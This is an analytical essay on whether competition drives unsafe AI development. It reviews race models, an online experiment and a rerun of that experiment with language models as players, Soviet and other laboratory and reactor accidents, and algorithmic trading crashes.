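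Roussel and colleagues' model allows the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, which they present as an advance. In the basic model, lower enmity has much the same effect. If the winner takes everything and the loss from a catastrophe is four times the value of winning, enmity is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and a leader with an advantage of 0.3 would take full precautions. What governments believe matters more, since a government that doubts the danger will race in either model. The 15% figure is also a judgement, based on surveys in which AI researchers gave widely differing answers. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

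### Two models of competing companies

Two further models from 2026 describe companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three laboratories that race each other with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research. The racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance is 6%.

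These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the model reproduced that half. Only the figures for the common rule are results. Under that rule, research nearly stops, falling from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the outcome by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

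The three laboratories race because each bears only a third of the danger its speed creates for them all, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates about 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk. If the problem of shared danger is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. So even in a model where everything is known, the share of the danger attributed to competition depends on which of the two is removed first. It also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up with time. Without that assumption, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule.

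Gan also finds that more safety work can lead to more haste. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, research would rise from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall, but only to about 54%. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model. The model does not include foreign rivals, but a companion paper covers verified restraint between countries.

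In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms would slow their AI development without being forced to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, more slowly than AI can advance at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge.

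At a low hazard rate, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied. At an intermediate rate, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a high rate, racing is unstable because a firm would do better by slowing down even if its rival kept going. Suppose, for example, that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, that safety advances half as fast as AI can, and that the hazard beyond the threshold is constant. Both firms then earn more by pacing themselves than by racing if that hazard exceeds 5% a year.

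Secrecy is harmful in this model, which seems to contradict the basic one. The results differ because the basic race happens only once, so information can only reveal how close the rivals are. In a continuing race, information also lets each side notice when the other speeds up and respond, and the prospect of that response discourages both from speeding up. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

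Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they mention this only in a footnote. In their model, each firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival, so both are richer if both advance. Two governments that care only about relative power would have less to gain from advancing together, though each would still be tempted to pull ahead. But a government might count its citizens' deaths as well as lost profits, which would make restraint easier.

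In several of these models, competitors hold back from a technology they know to be very dangerous. They are more willing to take chances when each deployment carries a moderate risk, or when they underestimate the risk.

### An experiment with human players

People don't necessarily behave as equilibrium models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and told each one to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

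Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

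Over nine rounds, the game's expected length, two players who always chose Safe would end with 59 units each. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could average about 99 units by choosing Unsafe just once, which would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

The payoffs in each round match those of an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful firms pay for their precautions and careless ones take a larger share of a fixed market. The model also includes a chance that somebody discovers the unsafe work, in which case the careless firm earns nothing. With the experiment's numbers, a firm facing a careful rival would earn more in a single round by cutting corners unless the chance of discovery exceeded 58%.

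Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting data, and neither was confirmed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a separate test of risk appetite to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. After seeing the first results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regression coefficients both show the 10% group playing Unsafe more.

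The findings in the paper's title and summary come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so, with a coefficient of about 0.6. For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, that would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The preregistered model allows for some pairs being more aggressive from the start. In that model, the coefficient for copying was only 0.28 and narrowly missed significance, so part of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

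The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only if both players had just played Safe, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for each player's first move, the difference was not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

The rules of the game could also explain why players who were behind chose Unsafe, even if they were not afraid of losing. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to win could choose Unsafe in every round without risk, and would earn more by doing so. A country that is behind in a real race does not have this protection, because an accident in its laboratories would hurt it whether or not it was about to win.

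Two other features limit what the experiment can show about governments. The risk was private, so one player's setback did not harm the opponent. If an accident can spread, a government bears only part of the harm it causes, which might make it more reckless, but it also has a reason to help its rival avoid accidents. The experiment did not test which effect would be stronger. Every pair also competed under the same rules, and no group developed the technology without a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition increases Unsafe play. That comparison would have been the most useful one for the claim about national rivalry, and it would have been easy to arrange in an experiment, unlike in history.

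### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Both original experimenters took part in the new study. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. Rates for the seven models in the two-player comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time.

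People differed from each other far more than repeated runs of one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven patterns of play, the human participants showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two, both of which began with a Safe move by each side. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Google models it was the maximum risk.

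The effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt gave its company a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%).

It is doubtful whether such models follow the game. When the researchers tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, which may well do better. Even so, a simulation in which the choice of model can move the result from 17% to 83% is a poor guide to what a government would do. The difference between models would matter more if governments or companies left decisions about speed and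 safety to such systems, since their choice of supplier could then affect how much risk they took.

### The assumption that safety costs speed

The race models and both experiments share the assumption that precautions slow a competitor down or make its technology less powerful. In the basic model, each unit of safety lowers a competitor's score by one unit. In one experiment, a Safe move covers two-thirds of the distance of an Unsafe one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states the assumption as an explicit condition. Two economies that care about their relative capability will cut safety to the minimum if work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) slows the growth of that capability.

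Safety can also help a competitor win. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected to the basic model, arguing that a team needs some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world. A forum comment carries little authority, but the point is sound, because a customer or an army has little use for a system that does the wrong thing. Stafford and colleagues concede in a footnote that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce some of the shared risks, but they say that gaining advantage and reducing risk conflict often enough to be worth studying.

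The risk of disaster in the basic model depends heavily on how much each unit of safety lowers the score. Suppose it lowers the score by half a unit instead of one. The laggard must then give up twice as much safety to make up the same distance, and the leader's safety doubles to 2Δ/e. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, the same as if the lead had doubled.

Now suppose that safety up to a level of 0.6 doesn't set a team back, because an AI less reliable than that would not win anyway, and that each increase above 0.6 sets it back as much as before. The laggard gains nothing by going below 0.6. The leader can therefore choose 0.9 and still win. This removes most of the danger, reducing the risk to 10%, even though the rivals are as hostile as before and the lead is the same size.

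Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on the precaution. Tests that catch everyday errors make a product better, so even a company in a hurry has reason to keep them. Precautions against rare disasters take time on every project and nearly always turn out to have been unnecessary, so a competitor that skips them will usually look faster and no less competent. If most of the victims would be outsiders, the competitor also keeps all the savings while bearing only part of the risk. The emergency brake in the Uber crash was a precaution of this sort. Rivalry is therefore most likely to weaken checks on rare failures that harm other people, which are also the ones that could spread through a market or a population.

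A government could hurry in this way without noticing any loss of quality, because its systems would still perform well in normal use. The strength of the effect depends on how much time such checks take and how much they reduce performance, and none of these studies measured this for a real AI system.

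## Two Soviet accidents, Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

If rivalry mainly weakens precautions against rare failures, the Cold War should have left examples, and two Soviet accidents look like candidates. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, apparently because nobody had replaced an exhaust filter. In 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station, and its emergency shutdown system probably contributed to the explosion. Drexel and Kelley compare a future Chinese AI accident to the Chernobyl disaster. The timing of the two accidents doesn't show that Cold War rivalry caused them.

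### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals that rarely infects people through the lungs. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey of laboratory accidents, the facility was preparing anthrax for missiles. Officials at the facility later told Russian newspapers that they had been developing a vaccine.

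In the usual account, given in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline much the same, adding that staff soon noticed the mistake. But he did not belong to the military part, which ran the facility. In 1994, Western scientists still regarded the cause of the release as unknown.

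The place and date are much better established, thanks to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives, and a list of the dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of these places were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

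Five patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes in the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illnesses on 4 April. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the wind's path, and autopsies had already shown that the victims inhaled the bacteria.

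Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Other estimates range from about 105 to a thousand deaths, and no figure is certain because the records were lost. The count of 66 is more credible because the compensation list, the graves and the autopsies largely agree. Alibekov claimed that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city, which looks far too high. At a ceramics factory directly downwind, 1 to 2% of the daytime workers fell ill. The same rate across the whole city would mean 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and the plume was too narrow to reach everyone.

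The cover-up lasted more than a decade. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States, and Meselson and three of his later co-authors found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said that the KGB had admitted a military cause.

Secrecy may also have caused deaths. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, and at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Officials then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they used posters to warn the public about meat and sick animals. If Alibekov is right that the staff soon noticed the missing filter, a prompt warning would have let doctors treat people before they fell ill.

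Rivalry helps to explain why the plant existed, but there is little sign that it made the workers careless. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, according to the trade magazine Infection Control Today. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but secretly expanded its own programme. Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Even so, nobody has produced evidence that a deadline or an American advance led anyone to neglect the filter, and workers at a vaccine factory could make the same mistake. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, which limited the damage.

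### The flaws in the Chernobyl reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, which used water to carry heat away from the fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. When it boiled into steam it absorbed fewer, so the reaction could speed up, which made more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The strength of this effect depended on how long the fuel had been in use and how many control rods were in the core.

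The control rods, which operators lower to slow the reaction, also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with water beneath it. As a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly increased. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and for the first few seconds an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction instead of slowing it.

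On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. They could not reach the planned power level, so they improvised and ran the test at a much lower level, with almost all the control rods raised. As the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam, and then the emergency rods went in. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power, but inserting the rods was probably decisive. The advisers blamed the staff for improvising, but much less than they had in 1986, when they relied on the Soviet account.

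Engineers had warnings of both flaws. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, in Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a government commission set up afterwards called for more work on the reactor's response to steam and on its emergency system, and experts at the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the science behind the design, wanted a faster emergency system. A 1991 Soviet inquiry, whose report the IAEA reprinted, took this as evidence that the commission's members knew the design was at fault. In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect during start-up tests at a plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded.

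The operators at Chernobyl did not know the real cause of the Leningrad accident. According to the 1991 inquiry, even the people in charge of running RBMK plants had not been told. After 1975 the authorities added a rule requiring operators to shut the reactor down if the control rods' remaining effect in the core fell below that of 15 standard rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed. He had an interest in saying so, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that operators did not understand the danger.

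Secrecy was only part of the explanation. After 1983, the chief designer told other RBMK plants about the rod effect and promised changes. He never made them, and nobody adopted the operating procedures he recommended. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The designers had not calculated how strong the steam effect would be below half power.

*Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that in July 1986, soon after the explosion, the head of the government's investigation told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". His commission still put the staff's mistakes first among the causes. At an international meeting in Vienna the next month, Soviet experts described the steam effect but left out the fault in the rods.

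### Production targets and cost

The Cold War influenced Chernobyl's design and oversight. Its RBMK reactors descended from reactors that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The ministry responsible for the design also ran the weapons programme, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of that ministry. Rivalry thus helped create a secretive organisation that supervised itself. But none of the evidence shows that officials shortened a check at Chernobyl because they feared falling behind the United States.

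The pressure to produce electricity is easier to document. In 1966 the government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1977, two-thirds of it from RBMK reactors. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in December 1983 without the turbine test, so staff were still trying to complete the test in 1986.

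Designers also accepted risks to save money and keep the electricity flowing. Their efforts to extract more energy from each load of fuel made the steam effect stronger. A 1965 draft included 68 emergency rods, but the final design for Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 24. In most emergencies, the system was meant to lower the reactor's power gradually instead of shutting it down at once, so that the plant could keep running. A country without a foreign rival could make all of these choices if it needed electricity and had a weak regulator.

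Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced corrections. They doubled the minimum from 15 rods to 30 and required operators to keep most rods partly inserted, a restriction close to one that engineers had proposed after the 1983 tests. So the main obstacle before 1986 was that the people who knew about the flaws either did not grasp how serious they were or had too little reason to pay for repairs.

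Warnings could also go to the wrong people. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, the KGB told the Party's Central Committee in 1979 about misaligned pillars and damaged waterproofing at Chernobyl's second reactor, and the committee filed the letter away. A Ukrainian commentary, LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), argues that the KGB regularly sent such reports to the Party instead of the ministry or specialists. These defects did not cause the explosion, but a warning about the rods would have been just as useless if it had gone only to Party officials.

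### Three Mile Island and the Beijing laboratory

The United States was in the same Cold War when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. It was a commercial plant in a country with a free press, yet its operators had also not received useful warnings. In Perrow's account, three of the four faults that combined there had happened before. Openness did not prevent the accident, but a strong containment building kept it small by holding in nearly all of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had only partial containment, although the 1991 Soviet inquiry found too little research to say whether full containment would have greatly reduced the damage.

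Openness made more difference after the accident. Three Mile Island led to far-reaching changes in how American nuclear plants prepared for emergencies. The IAEA's director general wrote that by 1986 the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons, which included the need for better operator training and systematic study of past incidents. Secrecy cannot explain that failure, because Soviet engineers could read about Three Mile Island.

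The 2004 infections with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, at a Beijing laboratory did not involve an arms race. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, identified 11 cases, one of them fatal. Four were laboratory workers at the National Institute of Virology. Most likely, researchers had used supposedly inactivated virus in an ordinary laboratory without checking that it was inactive. According to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, the World Health Organization (WHO) could not fully exclude other explanations.

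Two of the workers had fallen ill in February, but investigators discovered their infections only later. A student at the institute developed a fever on 25 March and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. Doctors first treated the nurse for a lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis, and she infected five more people. They did not diagnose the student until 23 April. Officials informed the WHO on 22 April, closed the institute the next day and quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui province. The outbreak was over within weeks. Liang and colleagues praise this response. Liang was a senior Beijing health official, but the WHO also judged the response swift and effective once the alarm had been raised.

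Similar accidents infected a researcher in Singapore and another in Taiwan in late 2003, but neither passed the virus on. These cases suggest that careless laboratory work is fairly common even without a race between states, and that the number of victims depends heavily on how soon someone recognises the disease.

### What kept some accidents small

| Accident | Part played by rivalry | Missed warnings | What limited the harm |
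|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Reason for the plant; no known effect on the filter | None known | The wind; anthrax rarely passes between people |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None known | Earlier failures of the same kinds | Containment building |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Origins of the design and of the ministry's secrecy | Leningrad in 1975, rod tests in 1983 | No barrier held |
| Beijing, 2004 | None known | Two sick researchers; accidents in Singapore and Taiwan | Quarantine and tracing of contacts |

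The clearest difference between the small accidents and the large ones is whether anything still contained the harm after the first precaution failed. At Three Mile Island a building did, and in Beijing health officials did. At Sverdlovsk the harm was limited mostly by luck, because the germ was not contagious. Missed warnings do not distinguish the small accidents from the large ones, because they appear in three of the four cases, including the one in an open society. Rivalry seems to do better, since the two deadliest accidents came from programmes with military origins. But both programmes were also secretive, so these cases cannot show whether rivalry or secrecy mattered more.

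Secrecy can remove that second defence. Two outbreaks of the same virus in Beijing allow a rough comparison. In 2003, after the official cover-up, the city recorded 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths. In 2004, when officials reported the outbreak soon after recognising it, there were 11 cases. Doctors in 2003 also faced an unfamiliar disease that was already spreading elsewhere in China, so openness was not the only difference.

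Secrecy therefore explains much of the damage better than haste does, but it is related to rivalry. States hide weapons programmes from their rivals, and the same habits keep information from their own doctors and engineers. Rivalry could make accidents worse in this way even if nobody hurried. This effect is mostly missing from the race models, because they define secrecy by what competitors know about each other.

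### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Soviet nuclear ministry was a state monopoly, and neither courts nor journalists could force it to explain an accident. Private AI companies can lose customers, and outsiders can expose their failures. They also have commercial reasons to hide failures, but usually less power to do so than the ministry had. The Soviet cases would be a closer match for a secret military AI programme than for a public chatbot.

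A company can also withdraw a faulty AI model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, whereas engineers had to refit the RBMK reactors one by one. Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models this way. The RBMK does resemble a widely used AI model in that a single design carried the same flaw to many sites.

Two famous disasters also give very little evidence of how often rivalry leads to accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the ban took effect in 1975. By contrast, Fiona Fleck reported in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* that laboratories were linked to four SARS outbreaks in less than a year after the 2003 epidemic. These counts don't show that weapons work is safer, because far more people work in ordinary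 laboratories and a secret programme can hide its accidents. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to know how many laboratories of each kind there were, how long they operated and how many accidents went unreported.

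## Trading crashes in the United States and China

Stock exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a trading crash in far more detail than an accident in a secret laboratory. The American flash crash of 2010 and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital are both well documented. They are mainly evidence about automation, because the best-documented programs involved followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The losses of Chinese quantitative funds in 2024 are less well documented, but at least one fund manager blamed AI for part of them.

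### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the American regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traders were nervous that day because of the European debt crisis.

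The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares. Early in the day, buyers had nearly $6 billion of E-mini orders waiting, but by 2:30 p.m. in New York only $2.65 billion remained.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of the same size, when it used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

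High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In those few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume. The extra volume made the selling program speed up. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing the same contracts around, it tries to sell 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

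The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. By then, waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices rose, so a large automated sale was not enough to keep the market falling once buyers had returned.

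There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Some traders had been buying the cheap E-mini while selling shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Their staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or a disaster had happened that they had not heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some sell orders had no minimum price, and the only bids left for them were "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the main indexes closed about 3% down.

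### Disagreements about the cause

Between 2:32 and 2:45, the mutual fund's program sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts sold by long-term sellers. Other investors therefore did most of this selling, although the official explanation emphasizes the fund's order.

The public mostly blamed high-frequency trading. Regulators' staff had partly relied on an early analysis by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, published as *The Flash Crash* (2010). In a 2014 revision of that paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they bought or sold the last contracts at a given price before slower traders could react. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour.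 Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

This is close to one of Perrow's normal accidents. Many of the fastest programs were trading as they did every day, which became dangerous in combination with a large sale and a shortage of buyers. There was also one plainly avoidable mistake, running such a large sale without a price limit.

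American authorities later named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In a settlement that the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. According to Hedgeweek, his main program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market until he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time. The steepest part of the fall began about a minute later.

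In another paper with the main title *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined orders as well as completed trades, to the millisecond, and found that sell orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think the nervous market and the large sale, which they attribute to the fund company Waddell & Reed, are enough to explain the crash. Sarao's role matters here because spoofing is deliberate manipulation, so a crash caused by it might not count as an accident. But even if his orders did help to set off the crash, they argue that he could not have foreseen it.

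Others look for the cause in the structure of the market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present what they call suggestive evidence that the trading that normally links different markets broke down, leaving a large seller in one market to rely on the few buyers there. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues against looking for a single trigger, because markets can gradually become so unstable that a small disturbance sets off a crash. If that is right, cancelling Waddell & Reed's order might only have delayed the crash.

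None of these explanations involves competition between states, though competition between firms played an indirect part. Kirilenko and colleagues argue in the 2014 version that the fastest firms' advantage made it costlier for slower market makers to stay in the market, which could leave fewer of them ready to buy in a crisis. They could not measure this cost because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

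### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight changed its order-routing software so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting that had once switched on Power Peg would now switch on the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the setting still switched on Power Peg.

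Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. When the function started running again in 2012, it did not stop sending orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

Knight could have caught the problem before trading began, because its systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not normally read these messages, which Knight had not designed as alerts. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not automatically stop new orders. Engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which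 caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

The SEC concluded that having a second person verify the installation could have prevented the accident. It is much less clear that competition had made Knight careless. Knight did face a deadline, less than a month after the SEC approved the exchange's programme. But it had never required a second check for this software, so there is no evidence that it skipped one to finish on time. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and had fixed only that particular problem. Knight's rivals and customers were commercial, and no government was pressing it to hurry for the sake of a national lead.

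Knight's failure affected other investors but didn't start a general crash. In 37 companies, Knight made more than half of all trades while the share price moved by over 10%, so some people paid too much or sold too cheaply. But the faulty code ran only on Knight's computers, and its errors partly offset each other. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, which is net buying of about $350 million. The mutual fund's program in 2010, by comparison, had sold $1.9 billion by the time trading paused.

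Most of the loss also fell on Knight's own capital. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm nearly went bankrupt, and it merged with another company the year after the error. The damage could have spread much further if a firm with less capital had made the same mistake, or if many brokers had used the same faulty software.

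### The Chinese quantitative funds in 2024

In the first weeks of 2024, Chinese quantitative funds, which use mathematical models to choose trades, lost heavily on shares in small companies. MSCI's *Micro-Cap Crowding and Liquidity Crunch in China Quant Funds* (2024) attributes the losses to borrowed money, many funds holding shares in the same small companies, and investors rushing into large ones.

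A popular strategy made this combination dangerous. Funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would cancel out. They used borrowed money to enlarge both bets, through contracts called direct market access (DMA) swaps. Suppose a fund has 100 million yuan of its own, holds 300 million yuan of small-company shares and bets the same amount against an index of large companies. It loses nothing if all shares fall by 10%, but if small-company shares fall by 10% while large-company shares rise by 5%, it loses 45 million yuan, nearly half its own money. It may then have to sell small-company shares to reduce its debts, which lowers the price for every fund that holds them.

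The Chinese government helped create this situation. *Risk.net*'s *How China's equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* reports that the government ordered state-backed funds to buy shares before the Lunar New Year to support the main indexes. Shares in large companies recovered, and the quant funds' trade collapsed. Yue (2024), in *Why Can't Quantitative Private Equity Escape the Vicious Circle of Leverage*, describes the result as a stampede out of the smallest companies. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund Man Group, compared it to August 2007, when several American model-driven funds suffered similar sudden losses. *South China Morning Post*'s *'Quant quake'* reports that he also blamed the intervention for making the losses worse.

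The losses were concentrated among funds that had borrowed money to make the same bet, so automated trading alone does not explain them. Advisor Perspectives' *China Quants Making Big Cap Bets Weather Stock Turmoil* (2024) reports that rules-based funds investing in large companies were almost unharmed. MSCI's broad index of mainland Chinese shares had gained 1.2% for the year by 23 February.

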